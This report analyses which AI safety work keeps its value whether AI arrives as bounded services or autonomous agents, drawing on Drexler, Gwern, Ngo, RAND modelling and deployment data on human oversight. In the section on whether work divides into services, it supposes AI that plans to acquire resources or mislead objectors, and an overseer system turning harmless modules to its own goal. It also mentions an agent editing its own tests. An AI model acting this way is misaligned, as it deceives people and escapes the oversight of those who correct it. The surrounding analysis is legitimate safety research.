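# AI safety research that keeps its value whether AI arrives as bounded services or autonomous agents

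## AI services and AI agents: the two futures and the dispute between them

AI safety research studies how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm through misuse, accidents or the pursuit of goals their developers never intended. Researchers monitor AI systems at work, test them for dangerous capabilities, examine how they compute their answers, protect them against theft and attack, and build tools for human oversight. All of this work depends on assumptions about what the systems are like, and researchers disagree about what form advanced AI will take. It may remain a large set of services, each of which performs a defined task and then stops, or it may come to consist mainly of agents that pursue a goal for days or weeks, choosing each next step themselves. The difference matters because a safeguard can rely on features that only one kind of system has. For instance,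 a reviewer can check the output of every stage only if the work is divided into stages.

### Models, scaffolds, services and agents

AI services and AI agents are both built on a model, a very large set of numerical parameters that training has adjusted to turn inputs such as text, images or code into useful outputs. Developers train a foundation model once, on broad data and at great expense, and then build many products on it. A model produces nothing until other software sends it an input. This surrounding software, called the scaffold, consists of the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it can call, any memory it keeps, and the loop that feeds results back to it. Benchmark reports usually call the scaffold a harness.

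An AI service delivers a bounded result for a defined task, using bounded resources and time. An AI agent is a system in which a model pursues a goal over many steps, choosing its own steps and tools. The same foundation model can power both, so they differ largely in the scaffold, the software around the model. A deployment is a fixed workflow if code written in advance decides the order of model calls and tool uses.

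An insurer might handle claims through a pipeline. One model call extracts the policy number, date, type of damage and amount from the claim form and photographs. A second classifies the claim as routine, complex or possibly fraudulent, and a third drafts a decision letter. A claims handler then checks the draft against the file and either signs it or sends it back. Code fixes the sequence, each call works only on what the code passes to it, and no memory carries over from one claim to the next.

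A company might give an agent the job of maintaining its software. The agent has the code repository, a command line and internet access, and it might be told to move the product to a new version of a payments library and get every test passing. It works for several days, reading the code, making a plan, editing files, running the tests, looking up errors online, installing packages and keeping notes for itself. Nobody has specified the order of these steps, and the engineer responsible may look only at the finished changes.

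In a services world, many systems like the insurer's pipeline do most AI work, and people or fixed code connect them. In an agent world, integrated systems like the maintenance agent do most of the work, handling whole projects from start to finish. Companies already deploy both kinds, so the dispute is about which will dominate as AI grows more capable.

### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), a technical report for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, gives the fullest statement of the services picture. Drexler was arguing against an older habit of imagining very advanced AI as a single rational agent that tries to maximize a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. In the usual story, this agent improves its own design until it far exceeds human ability. Drexler proposed starting instead from the research and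 development that actually produces AI systems, and from the tasks those systems perform for people.

On self-improvement, he argues that advances in AI allow people to automate human tasks bit by bit, including the tasks that make up AI research and development. Those advances will therefore speed up AI research and development and automate it, in the limit almost completely. Each improvement then helps produce the next across a system of laboratories, tools and products, without any single program that rewrites its own code.

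General capability arises in a similar way. No single service can do everything, but the set can include services that develop new ones. When a client brings a task that no existing service covers, development services interpret the request, ask for clarification, propose a design, build and test it, monitor it after release and upgrade it. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS, and he intends "comprehensive" to mean what "general" means in artificial general intelligence (AGI). Agents are one class of product among others in this scheme, and Drexler counts a stable agent with a bounded task as a service.

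Drexler doubts the usefulness of what he calls an AGI agent, a unified, self-modifying system with its own goals in the wider world. The software-maintenance agent is not obviously that. It chooses its own steps, so it is an agent in the ordinary present-day sense, but its job has an end and it need not alter its own model while it works. This distinction narrows the dispute, because somebody could accept everything Drexler says about AGI agents and still expect maintenance agents to be widespread.

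Much of the safety benefit he claims comes from separating development from use. His main example is language translation. A translation system could draw on enormous knowledge of history, psychology and engineering and still do nothing except turn one text into another. It does not need to contain the machinery for building AI systems. Developers can use far more computation to build the system than it uses in service, and they can pool experience from many deployed copies, as makers of self-driving cars do with the miles their fleets drive. Because the product does not change after release, they can also test it at length beforehand.

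In Section 12 of the report, "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler answers two arguments that such agents are unavoidable. The first is that self-improving AI will almost inevitably turn into an AGI agent, and he responds by pointing to research automation that works without one. The second is that AGI agents would be too useful to resist. He replies that buyers care about the scope, quality, reliability and cost of what a system does for them, so a general agent adds little that anyone would pay for if development services can supply any particular capability on request. He grants that scientific curiosity will still draw people towards building one, but thinks the stronger drives of economic and military competition do not require it.

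He also lists things engineers can do with a structured set of components but not easily with one opaque agent. They can test parts separately, limit the information each part receives, reset a part so that it retains nothing, and have independent systems criticise one another's proposals. He believes that this diversity also makes it possible to prevent collusion between AI systems. In the insurer's pipeline, most of these measures take almost no extra work. The extraction step, for example, needs no information about what will be in the letter.

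Drexler thinks that AI development already follows the services pattern, and that developers should keep to it deliberately because it is safer. He considers it fortunate that his recommendation matches current practice, since people adopt safety measures more readily when the measures fit what the industry is already doing. But this match is also a weak point, because if agents turn out cheaper or better than services, his description will be wrong and developers who follow his recommendation will give up savings or performance.

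Drexler concedes that AGI will probably arrive unless people actively prevent it, that advanced services would make it easier to build, and that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents. He also lists dangers of services themselves, including more powerful bad actors and agent-like behaviour emerging from many interacting components. In 2023, after large language models had arrived, he wrote that the services picture adds to concerns about agents and does not replace them. He also acknowledged that these models made building general agents directly look easier than he had thought, because they showed how a single system could have a very wide range of abilities.

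### Whether agents win on speed and ability

The best-known case for the other side is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the independent writer Gwern. The essay disputes Holden Karnofsky's idea of "tool AI", which is modeled on Google Maps. A tool calculates which action would score best on some measure and displays the answer to a person, while an agent does the same calculation and then carries out the action. Karnofsky hoped that very capable AI could remain a tool. Gwern argues that it will not, because agents are more intelligent than tools and have an economic advantage over them.

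The economic argument rests on Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that limits how much a process can speed up when only part of it gets faster. If people account for a share h of the total time, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/h times as fast. For example, if a human overseer causes half of a trading algorithm's delay, faster software can at most double its speed. Or suppose an insurance claim takes eight minutes to process, six of which are the handler's review. Infinitely fast software would cut the total to six minutes, while removing the handler would cut it to two. As the software gets faster, the handler's review takes up a larger share of the total time.

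The human share of the work may not stay useful either. Gwern's example is advanced chess, in which people play with computer assistance. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later, the human players mainly picked among the machine's suggestions. From about 2007, by Gwern's account, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick, and people's role shrank to preparing openings. Overseers also lose skill as they practise less, so their checks get worse as well as rarer. Gwern acknowledges that the law, fear of rare disasters and worry about failures that affect many systems at once may each slow or stop adoption in a given field, but the essay holds that the pressure for it never goes away.

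The argument from intelligence begins with a short proof. An agent that only communicates is a tool, so tools are a special case of agents. An agent with enough data to learn when acting is unhelpful can therefore do at least as well as any tool. The rest is a long survey of machine-learning research in which systems improved when they were allowed to choose which part of an input to attend to, how long to compute, which examples to learn from, or even how to design the network. AlphaGo, the Go program, reached professional standard by learning to predict the moves of human players, then surpassed all humans by playing against itself.

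Drexler has a good answer to a large part of this survey. Many of the choices it describes happen during training or design, and his scheme assigns that work to development services. AlphaGo explored freely during training, but the resulting product was a system that plays Go. The evidence therefore shows that agent-like learning produces better systems, which Drexler does not deny, but it bears less directly on whether the deployed system must be an agent. The maintenance agent is a harder case for him because it cannot predict which error message it will meet on the third day, and what it should do next depends on what it has just found.

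The economic argument holds up better, but it gives a reason to remove people, which is slightly different from the conclusion in Gwern's title. An insurer could delete the sign-off step and send the drafted letters automatically, and the result would still be a fixed workflow of bounded services. Human checks may therefore disappear in a services world too.

### Whether work divides into services

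Richard Ngo wrote the objections in *Comments on CAIS* after several months of conversation with Drexler. He is sympathetic to the prediction that AI services could replace people in most cognitively demanding jobs well before anyone builds a single system that does everything, but he has doubts about what happens after that. He argues that it is harder to ensure that more powerful services are safe, but also harder to combine weaker ones into something that can compete with a unified agent.

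One of Ngo's premises is that many complex tasks do not split into separable parts. His example is writing his own essay, which required him to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it constantly, and draw on a wide background of other knowledge. He cannot see how one service could understand the ideas and pass that understanding to another that does the writing. He doubts that people can specify modules, or even comprehend them, without falling behind systems that learn their own internal divisions, though he does not object to modular AI as such. In his view, end-to-end training, in which one network learns the whole path from input to output, was already outperforming hand-designed structure on fairly simple tasks. And if any useful computation counts as a service, whether or not anybody can say what it does, then each lobe of the brain is a service too, and calling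 a system a service no longer gives any reason to think it is safe.

A related premise is that different services need similar abilities, just as people use most of the same mental abilities for most of what they do. For example, reading an insurance claim and writing a letter about it both require understanding what happened to the policyholder. If this is right, merging services into one system would be more efficient, and a system that learns new tasks quickly would spare its owners from retraining it.

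Drexler replies that a unified agent also needs some mechanism to combine its abilities, and that putting this mechanism inside an opaque system hides its complexity without removing it. The same mechanism could coordinate separate services, and CAIS explicitly includes the service of coordinating others behind a seamless interface. He has added that direct links between distant skills, such as organic synthesis and ancient Greek, are probably sparse. This seems right about chemistry and Greek, but it is less persuasive about a single large project, such as Ngo's example, where the parts depend on one another.

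The reply also leads to Ngo's other main objection, which is about the overseer, the service that coordinates the others. To combine many bounded modules for arbitrary new tasks, it would need broad knowledge of the world, strong planning ability and long periods to carry out and monitor its plans. If the overseer is goal-directed, it can use all the modules for its own goal, and the whole system would then behave much like the agent that the design was meant to avoid, even though the modules are harmless individually. Ngo expects Drexler to answer that the overseer would itself consist of bounded services, which would return them to their disagreement about how competitive such a decomposition is.

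Suppose one AI service thinks for an hour and produces a plan for curing a disease, and another carries out the plan step by step. Both services are bounded, but the plan can still include acquiring resources or misleading people who might object, because limiting the planner's running time does not restrict what it proposes. Separating planning from execution lets someone read the plan before anything happens, but this helps only as long as someone does. Ngo thinks efficiency will erode this safeguard as well. Once a chief executive can improve neither the strategy that one AI recommends nor the way another carries it out, the company has no reason to keep the executive, and the remaining systems may merge into one with an instruction such as "maximise shareholder value". According to Ngo, Drexler agrees that this is dangerous and finds it more relevant than other threat models.

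A third view, between these two, is that the answer depends on scale. On this view, a structured arrangement of parts does better at any given task until data, computing power and model capacity pass some threshold. Above that threshold, a single integrated system does better, at least on the kinds of cases it trained on. Harder tasks have higher thresholds, so as resources grow, integrated systems take over one task after another while people keep finding harder tasks that only a structured arrangement can manage. For example, the insurer's separate calls might collapse into one at about the time a chain of services first made some much larger job possible. Services would therefore come first in each field but not last there. The view applies this pattern up to roughly human-level AI and includes no firm prediction beyond that point.

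On the same view, whether a system is opaque and tightly integrated is a separate question from whether it pursues long-term goals, though the word "agent" tends to blur the two. An integrated model that handles a whole claim in one pass would be harder to inspect than the pipeline, but it might still do nothing beyond settling claims. Ngo finds CAIS most valuable as a research agenda on systems with bounded parts, and less useful as a guide to the period that worries him most. He also draws conclusions about research priorities from this judgement.

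### What autonomy might be worth

If commercial pressure decides the outcome, its size matters. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, estimated it for the research organisation RAND by comparing two deliberately extreme scenarios. In "Tool World" AI only assists people, while in "Agent World" it can replace them entirely and also multiply. Sytsma simulated both from 2025 to 2045 in 1,000 runs, drawing the uncertain quantities at random.

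The growth model is a standard one. In Tool World, output is

Y = K^α · (A · L)^(1−α)

where K is physical capital, L the number of human workers, A the level of technology, and α, set at 0.35, governs capital's share of output. In Agent World, L + ωN takes the place of L. Here N is the number of AI agents, which depends on the stock of computing hardware, and ω is the number of human workers to which each agent is equivalent, somewhere between 1 and 10. Research follows the same pattern: AI tools raise the output of each human researcher by 10 to 90 percent, whereas agents join the research workforce as additional members.

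Mean annual growth was 5.8 percent in Agent World, 2.0 percent in Tool World and 1.8 percent with no AI. Agent World's lead over Tool World averaged 3.8 percentage points a year, with a median of 2.6. Tool World did better in about 2 percent of runs, and only slightly, when agents were inefficient and computing power was scarce. By 2045 the Agent World economy was on average 3.55 times as large as Tool World's. Extreme cases raise this average considerably, since growing at 5.8 instead of 2.0 percent for twenty years would make an economy only about 2.1 times as large.

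Much of this result follows from the model's assumptions. Sytsma assumes that alignment (making AI systems pursue what their developers intend) is already solved and that the transition causes no disruption. Labour in Tool World can grow only as fast as the population, at 0.7 percent a year falling to 0.5, while Agent World can add workers by buying chips, so Sytsma calls the direction of the result unsurprising. The model also treats human and AI labour as perfect substitutes. If they complement each other, as some studies of current AI suggest, the supply of human workers would limit Agent World too, and its lead would shrink.

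Tool World also differs from the world Drexler describes. His services can in time perform every human task, including AI research, whereas in Tool World AI never replaces a worker. An economy run by fully automated pipelines would fall under Sytsma's Agent World. So the 3.8 points measure the gain from doing without human labour, and they support Gwern's argument about removing people far more than any claim that unified agents outperform coordinated services. The exact number is also very uncertain. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found published forecasts of AI's addition to annual growth over the next decade that range from 0.1 to 30 percent. In Sytsma's own simulations, the most influential quantity was the number of agents that a unit of computing power can support. There is no direct evidence for this quantity, and it varied a thousandfold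 between runs.

Sytsma also found that a planner would prefer Tool World only if its other advantages, such as safety or stability, were worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times one year's GDP over the period to 2045. The lower figure is for the most risk-averse planner. Sytsma considers this a fairly low bar if the alternative carries a real chance of catastrophe.

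## Fixed workflows and autonomous agents in today's deployments

Companies that deploy language models already choose between designs like the insurer's pipeline and designs like the software-maintenance agent. Engineers usually describe the choice in terms from *Building effective agents*, a guide Anthropic published in December 2024. The guide calls a system a workflow if code sets the sequence of steps and an agent if the model does. It describes most agents as a model using tools in a loop. The model calls a tool, reads the result and picks the next call until it finishes, reaches a limit on the number of rounds or needs human input.

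Workflows come in several patterns. A chain passes each call's output to the next call, a router sends different kinds of input to different prompts, and a parallel design runs several calls at once and combines the answers. The insurer's pipeline is a chain, and it would also include a router if it sent complex claims to a separate prompt. Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are predictable, and agents for open-ended problems where nobody can predict the number of steps. It warns that agents cost more and that their errors can compound.

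This distinction depends only on who chooses the next step, not on whether anyone is supervising the system. A workflow can run unattended all night, for example, and an agent may need permission before every command.

### Degrees of autonomy

Supervision needs a scale of its own. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and they distinguish five levels by the role left to the user. Applied to the job of moving a product to a new payments library, the levels look like this:

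| Level | User's role | The payments-library job |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The engineer plans and carries out the move; the agent suggests code when asked |
| 2 | Collaborator | Engineer and agent share the planning and the work, and the engineer can take over any part |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks the engineer for advice and preferences |
| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the engineer only for passwords, obstacles it cannot get past and sign-off on important actions |
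| 5 | Observer | The engineer can read the logs and switch the agent off, but cannot steer it |

Feng and colleagues stress that developers choose an agent's level of autonomy. A very capable model can work at level 1, and a weak one can work at level 5 if the task is easy. They also distinguish autonomy from agency, which is the capacity to act and depends partly on the agent's tools. An agent that can only call a calculator has little agency, but it has high autonomy if it runs all day without supervision.

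Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, grade AI systems from 0 to 5 on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can change its surroundings, and how much those surroundings matter), goal complexity, and generality. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4 for autonomy, efficacy and goal complexity but only 2 for generality, because all it does is drive. The chatbot ChatGPT-3.5 gets 2 for autonomy and efficacy and 3 for the other two. The car is more autonomous than the chatbot but narrower, so systems can't be ranked on a single scale from service to agent. Drexler could reasonably call the car a service, because each trip is a bounded task.

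Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also point out that the same model has a different profile when developers add tools or memory, or deploy it where its actions have larger consequences. The models companies have bought are therefore weak evidence of whether AI is arriving as bounded services or autonomous agents.

The scales also don't line up with each other. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of such schemes, states that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, yet *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) places several web-browsing products at levels 4 and 5. Both can be right, because the top grade in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scheme requires a system to perform all tasks without oversight, whereas Feng's level 5 requires only that the user cannot steer the current task.

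### Systems that mix workflow and agent

Many real systems combine the two designs. Suppose the insurer replaces its classification call with an agent that investigates suspicious claims and chooses which records to search. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh et al., 2025) describes a similar system that helps clinicians get insurers' approval for treatment. It always looks up the patient's coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order, but the model decides how to carry out each stage. A combined system is best classed as a fixed workflow if the code limits what the agentic stage receives, which tools it has and when it must return an answer. The fixed stages would do very little to restrain an agent that could run for a day, write to policyholders and alter records.

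In the reverse arrangement, an agent calls fixed services. The maintenance agent might use a test runner, a translation model and a security scanner, each of which does one bounded task. But the model directing them decides which to call, in what order and when to stop, so the system is an agent. Ngo's worry about an overseer that coordinates harmless modules applies directly to it. Narrow tools still limit the damage any one call can do, as they do for the agent with the calculator.

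An orchestrator, a model that divides a job into pieces and hands them to other copies of itself, is harder to classify. Anthropic lists this design among its workflows and gives the example of coding products that change many files at once. That classification is doubtful by Anthropic's own definition, because the code fixes only the outer routine of dividing, delegating and combining, while the orchestrator decides what the pieces are. Osmani's *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, a practitioner's survey of coding tools, describes orchestrators that work continuously through a company's backlog of tasks, with people stepping in only when something fails. Each copy could pass for a service, since it receives a small task, returns a result and stops, but the system as a whole chooses its own steps towards a large goal, so it belongs with the agents. Some of the best usage data records calls one at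 a time, which would make such a system look like many separate services.

### What organisations have built

Pan and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on whether developers or AI systems decide the sequence of steps. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, focusing on the 86 survey responses about systems in production or on trial. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers had laid out the sequence of tasks. Only one team allowed unconstrained exploration, in a sandbox sealed off from live systems and with rigorous automated checks on the results.

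Sixty of the survey respondents also reported how many steps their system takes before a person intervenes. Sixty-eight percent of the systems take ten or fewer steps, and 47 percent take fewer than five. These figures measure how closely people supervise the systems, not who chooses the steps. A system that chooses eight steps for itself and then waits for review is a closely supervised agent, so the figures don't show that 68 percent of the systems are workflows.

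The interviewed teams said they deliberately limited autonomy to keep their systems reliable and experts involved. Part of the difficulty is checking whether a system's work is good. Coding agents can compile a program and run its tests within minutes, but a system that handles insurance approvals may get feedback much later, as a financial loss or a delay for a patient. This helps explain why autonomy has gone furthest in software.

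Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks and events about agents, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They ask readers to treat the results as qualitative evidence rather than fixed estimates of how common each design is. The survey also probably makes workflows look rarer than they are, because it was aimed at people who build agents. A company that regards its claims pipeline as ordinary software would have had little reason to answer.

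The AI Agent Index covers 30 products that anyone can buy or use, chosen from 95 candidates as of the end of 2025. To qualify, a product had to choose its own tools, make at least three tool calls unaided, change things in its environment and handle general tasks. It also had to be well known or come from a major developer. Because the index selects for autonomy, it can show what forms autonomy takes but not how common it is. Twelve of the products are chat applications with tools, five operate a browser or a whole device, and 13 are business platforms. The index is based on public documentation, not on tests of how the products behave.

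On the business platforms, customers typically lay out a workflow, much of it by hand, and place agentic actions inside its stages. Staufer and colleagues found that systems built on six of the 13 platforms then often run at autonomy levels 3 to 5. An incoming email or a database change triggers them, and nobody is involved while they work. Commercial products can therefore already follow a path fixed in advance and run without human involvement.

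### How closely people supervise agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) contains the largest body of usage data, much of it about Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Claude Code's default setting requires users to approve each action, but they can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while those who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40 percent.

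Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for newcomers. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic attributes the difference to people no longer checking each action beforehand and watching for trouble instead. That fits the numbers, though Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more correction.

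The median turn lasts about 45 seconds. The longest one in a thousand grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat as the number of users doubled. The growth was steady, without jumps when new models came out, so Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than people were giving them. As further support, it cites tests by the evaluation organisation METR in which models complete much longer tasks, although those tests measure how long the work would take a person. Turn length also understates the size of a project, since one project can take many turns.

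Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' systems had made through its API. About 73 percent appeared to involve a person in some way, and only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. Human involvement fell from 87 percent of calls on the simplest tasks to 67 percent on highly complex ones, which are the kind of work for which companies most need agents.

These percentages are rough. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes reported a human where there was none, so Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper limits. A customer's staff might still review the work later, where Anthropic cannot see them. The sample also counts calls rather than deployments, which gives extra weight to long coding jobs. Anthropic cannot reliably link a customer's separate calls into one session, so an orchestrator with fifty copies of Claude could look much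 the same as fifty unrelated pipelines.

### Whether dividing the work improves results

Drexler's view depends on many components working together being able to match a single integrated system, and Ngo doubts that most complex tasks can be divided so cleanly. Anthropic reports in its guide for engineers that models generally do better on complicated tasks when a separate model call handles each consideration, but gives no figures.

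*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reports a controlled comparison of a single agent with four kinds of team. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, task and design. The four kinds of team were: independent agents whose answers the system merely joined together, a centralised team under an orchestrator that checked its members' work, a decentralised team whose members debated with one another, and a hybrid of the centralised and decentralised designs. Every design had the same tools and a matched computing budget, so each member of a team had less computation available than an agent working alone.

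| Benchmark | Kind of task | Change in success rate relative to a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | +57% to +81% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | −35% to +9% |
| WorkBench | Common office tasks | −11% to +6% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | −19% (centralised) to +2% (independent) |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing faults in real software | −15% to −2% |
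| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | −70% to −39% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among several agents because they can search different sources at the same time, while a single agent has to search them in turn and runs out of room. The centralised team succeeded on 63 percent of these tasks, compared with 35 percent for the single agent. Planning in Minecraft has to be done one step at a time. To craft a wall, a single agent looks up the recipe, moves the materials and crafts the item. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe, another to check an inventory that all of them could already see, and a third to craft the wall. The first two contributed nothing and used up part of the budget.

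The study's most striking numbers concern errors, and they are easy to misread. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplify errors 17.2 times and centralised teams 4.4 times. These factors come from an analysis of the text that the agents generated, and they estimate how much extra work failures of coordination cause. The effect on final results is much smaller. If P is the share of tasks a system completes, its error rate is E = 1 − P, and the amplification at the level of whole tasks is

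A = E(team) / E(single agent)

This came to roughly 1.1 to 1.3. In the worst case in the table, independent teams cut success in PlanCraft from 56.8 to 17.0 percent, so the error rate rose from 43.2 to 83.0 percent, a factor of only 1.9. For centralised teams on financial analysis, the factor was about 0.57. Teams with a checking stage contain errors better than teams without one.

Ngo's objection therefore holds for some tasks and fails for others. On software repair, the closest of the six tasks to the maintenance agent's job, the single agent did slightly better. Kim and colleagues also found that adding agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent could complete more than about 45 percent of the tasks. As models improve, single agents will pass that threshold on more kinds of work, which fits the view that integrated systems take over one task after another. *Safety and Fairness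 in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026), a position paper, adds that larger models working together correct one another less than small ones do, because their more persuasive reasoning makes the others defer.

These results don't settle whether services or agents will prevail. Models chose their own steps in all five designs, so Kim and colleagues never tested a workflow written by an engineer who understood the task, which is what most of Pan's teams had built. The equal budgets also put teams of agents at a disadvantage that a company could remove by paying for more computation. The two programming benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination, so small differences on them deserve little weight.

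### The present mix and how fast it is changing

Nobody has measured what share of AI work fixed workflows and agents each perform. If Pan's interviews are a fair guide, about four in five of the business systems that people call agents resemble bounded services, and the proportion among all business uses of language models is probably higher. Software development, which accounts for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample, is the exception because people there already give the model whole tasks and let it decide how to do them. Agents would therefore have a larger share if we counted the volume of work instead of the number of deployments, since one long coding job can involve far more model calls than one insurance claim.

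The broadest evidence of change comes from the latest survey by the consulting firm McKinsey. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in annual revenue said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations the figure stayed at 22 percent. Chatbots, which wait for a person after each reply, remain more common. According to ITPro's *McKinsey says AI is finally paying off for enterprises*, 47 percent of respondents were scaling chatbots across the enterprise, compared with about two in ten for agents.

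IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports that the latest survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* gives 1,993 participants in 105 countries for the previous survey, so some of the change may reflect who answered. Respondents said whether their organisation was scaling agents, but not how much work the agents did. Few reported scaling them even in the leading business functions, with 12 percent of all respondents doing so in IT, 11 percent in knowledge management and 10 percent in software engineering. Manufacturing came last, at 3 percent.

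A rise of 13 percentage points in a year is fast, but it may overstate how many large organisations moved from workflows to agents. Companies call many of the products in the AI Agent Index "agents", including platforms on which customers set the sequence of steps themselves. Some of the growth probably comes from workflows with one or two agentic stages, which would still belong mainly to the services world.

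The shift toward agents is clearer in software. In a later report based on about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic notes that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with some coding-agent activity had more than doubled since late 2025. Claude Code's users were spending an average of 20 hours a week with it. Whether other fields follow depends partly on whether they can find checks as quick and cheap as software tests. Pan and colleagues finished collecting their data in November 2025, and repeating their question about who sets the sequence of tasks would be the best way to find out how far the balance has shifted since.

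## How to judge whether safety work keeps its value

A safety project that starts today may take years to produce anything usable, and by then the mix of workflows and agents may have shifted a long way. Whoever funds or joins the project needs some estimate of what it would be worth in either case. The safety value of a piece of work is the amount by which it lowers the expected harm from AI, compared with the same world without it. Transfer is the share of that value in one world that remains in the other. If V(S) is the value in a services world and V(A) the value in an agent world, the transfer from services to agents is

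T = V(A) / V(S)

A tool worth 10 units in a services world and 1 in an agent world has a transfer of 10 percent. Transfer exceeds 100 percent if the work is worth more in the agent world. A project worth almost nothing in both worlds can still have a transfer of 100 percent, so high transfer does not make work valuable.

### Artefacts, methods and people

Suppose the insurer pays a team to build a verifier for its claims pipeline. The verifier compares the amount in each draft letter with the amount on the claim form and holds back any letter where the two differ. This program is an artefact, like a dataset or other finished tool, and it is useless for checking an agent that is moving software to a new payments library. The method of comparing a system's output with a record the system cannot alter still applies. For example, the engineer can keep a copy of the tests where the agent has no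 permission to edit them. The team also remains useful, as do any working relationships it has built with the insurer's engineers.

Krakovna argued in *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (2017) that solutions are likely to transfer to some degree if future systems use algorithms similar to present ones. She added that even if future systems are different, tests on current systems might teach researchers something general. If so, the method would still be useful even if the specific solution no longer worked.

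Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a self-described rough research note, argues that safety work aimed at an early date for fully automated AI research also builds a research community, which can turn to other problems if automation comes later. The note is about when AI research will be automated, not whether services or agents will do it, but the same should hold for a team that prepares for services and gets agents. Almost any project trains people, though, so this is a reason to prefer one project over another only if it trains more of them or teaches them something more widely useful.

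### The five bounding assumptions

RAND developed a method for finding out what a plan depends on for the US Army, whose long-range planners had been extrapolating trends into a single likely future. *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) defines an assumption as a claim about the future that underlies an organisation's present plans. An assumption is important if its failure would force significant changes to those plans.

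Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, illustrates this with a dinner for two on a restaurant patio. The plan depends heavily on the guest being free, so that assumption is "load-bearing". It is also vulnerable if the dinner is a first date, but fairly safe if it is for a spouse's birthday. Assumptions that are both load-bearing and vulnerable cause the worst surprises, particularly when nobody has written them down. Dewar describes a manufacturer that took continued economic growth for granted in its plans in late 2000. The head of planning seemed taken aback when consultants pointed this out, and the market turned before the company had fully considered a downturn.

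Safety work for AI services can depend on five assumptions of this kind, each about a property that services often have and agents often lack.

| Bounding assumption | The insurer's pipeline | The maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | Each call does one job that the developers defined beforehand | The job includes whatever turns out to be necessary to get the tests passing |
| Preset path | Code sets the order of the calls | The model picks each step after seeing the last result |
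| Short run without memory | Nothing carries over from one claim to the next | The agent works for days and keeps notes |
| Human check between steps | A handler reads each draft before it goes out | The engineer may look only at the finished changes |
| Differing components | Different models can do the extracting, drafting and checking | One model can plan, do and review everything |

Safety work keeps its value to the extent that it doesn't depend on these assumptions. To judge a piece of work, we can suppose that each assumption in turn is false and estimate how much of the work's value is left. The verifier needs a fixed task, because its developers had to know in advance that every letter states an amount. It also needs a preset path, because the code has to send every letter through the verifier. A permission system, which blocks any action that isn't on an approved list, doesn't need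 a preset path, because it works the same way whether code or a model chose the action. It depends slightly on a fixed task, since a short list of approved actions is easier to write for insurance claims than for software maintenance.

The list and the rule are original to this report, and nobody has validated them. Another author might divide the properties differently.

Counting the bounding assumptions behind a piece of safety work exaggerates its fragility, because the assumptions are not independent. Replacing a pipeline with an agent usually removes several of them at once. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* criticizes Google's safety plan of April 2025 for depending on at least eight conditions and failing if any one of them does. If eight conditions were independent and each had a 90 percent chance of holding, all eight would hold only 43 percent of the time, but the chance is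 higher when conditions tend to fail together.

One of these conditions can still fail while the others hold. Some business platforms already run preset paths with no human check. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) argues that AGI may first emerge as a patchwork of less general agents with complementary skills. The components of such a system would differ, as Drexler expects, but nobody would have set the path. A safeguard that needs only differing components might still work there, but the insurer's verifier would not.

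Checking the five assumptions shows only what safety work designed for services would lose if AI arrived as agents. Work designed for agents can also lose value if AI arrives as services. For example, Center on Long-Term Risk's *Strategic implications of AI scenarios* suggests that research on the control problem (keeping a very capable AI under human control) loses at least some of its application if AI turns out to be like an economy. A full assessment therefore needs to estimate the work's value in both cases.

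### Combining the two values

Let p be the probability of a services world. The expected value of a piece of work is then

EV = p × V(S) + (1 − p) × V(A)

The values in this table are invented to show how the formula works.

| Work | Value in a services world | Value in an agent world | EV if p = 0.5 | EV if p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission system | 6 | 8 | 7.0 | 6.4 |
| Pipeline verifier | 10 | 1 | 5.5 | 8.2 |

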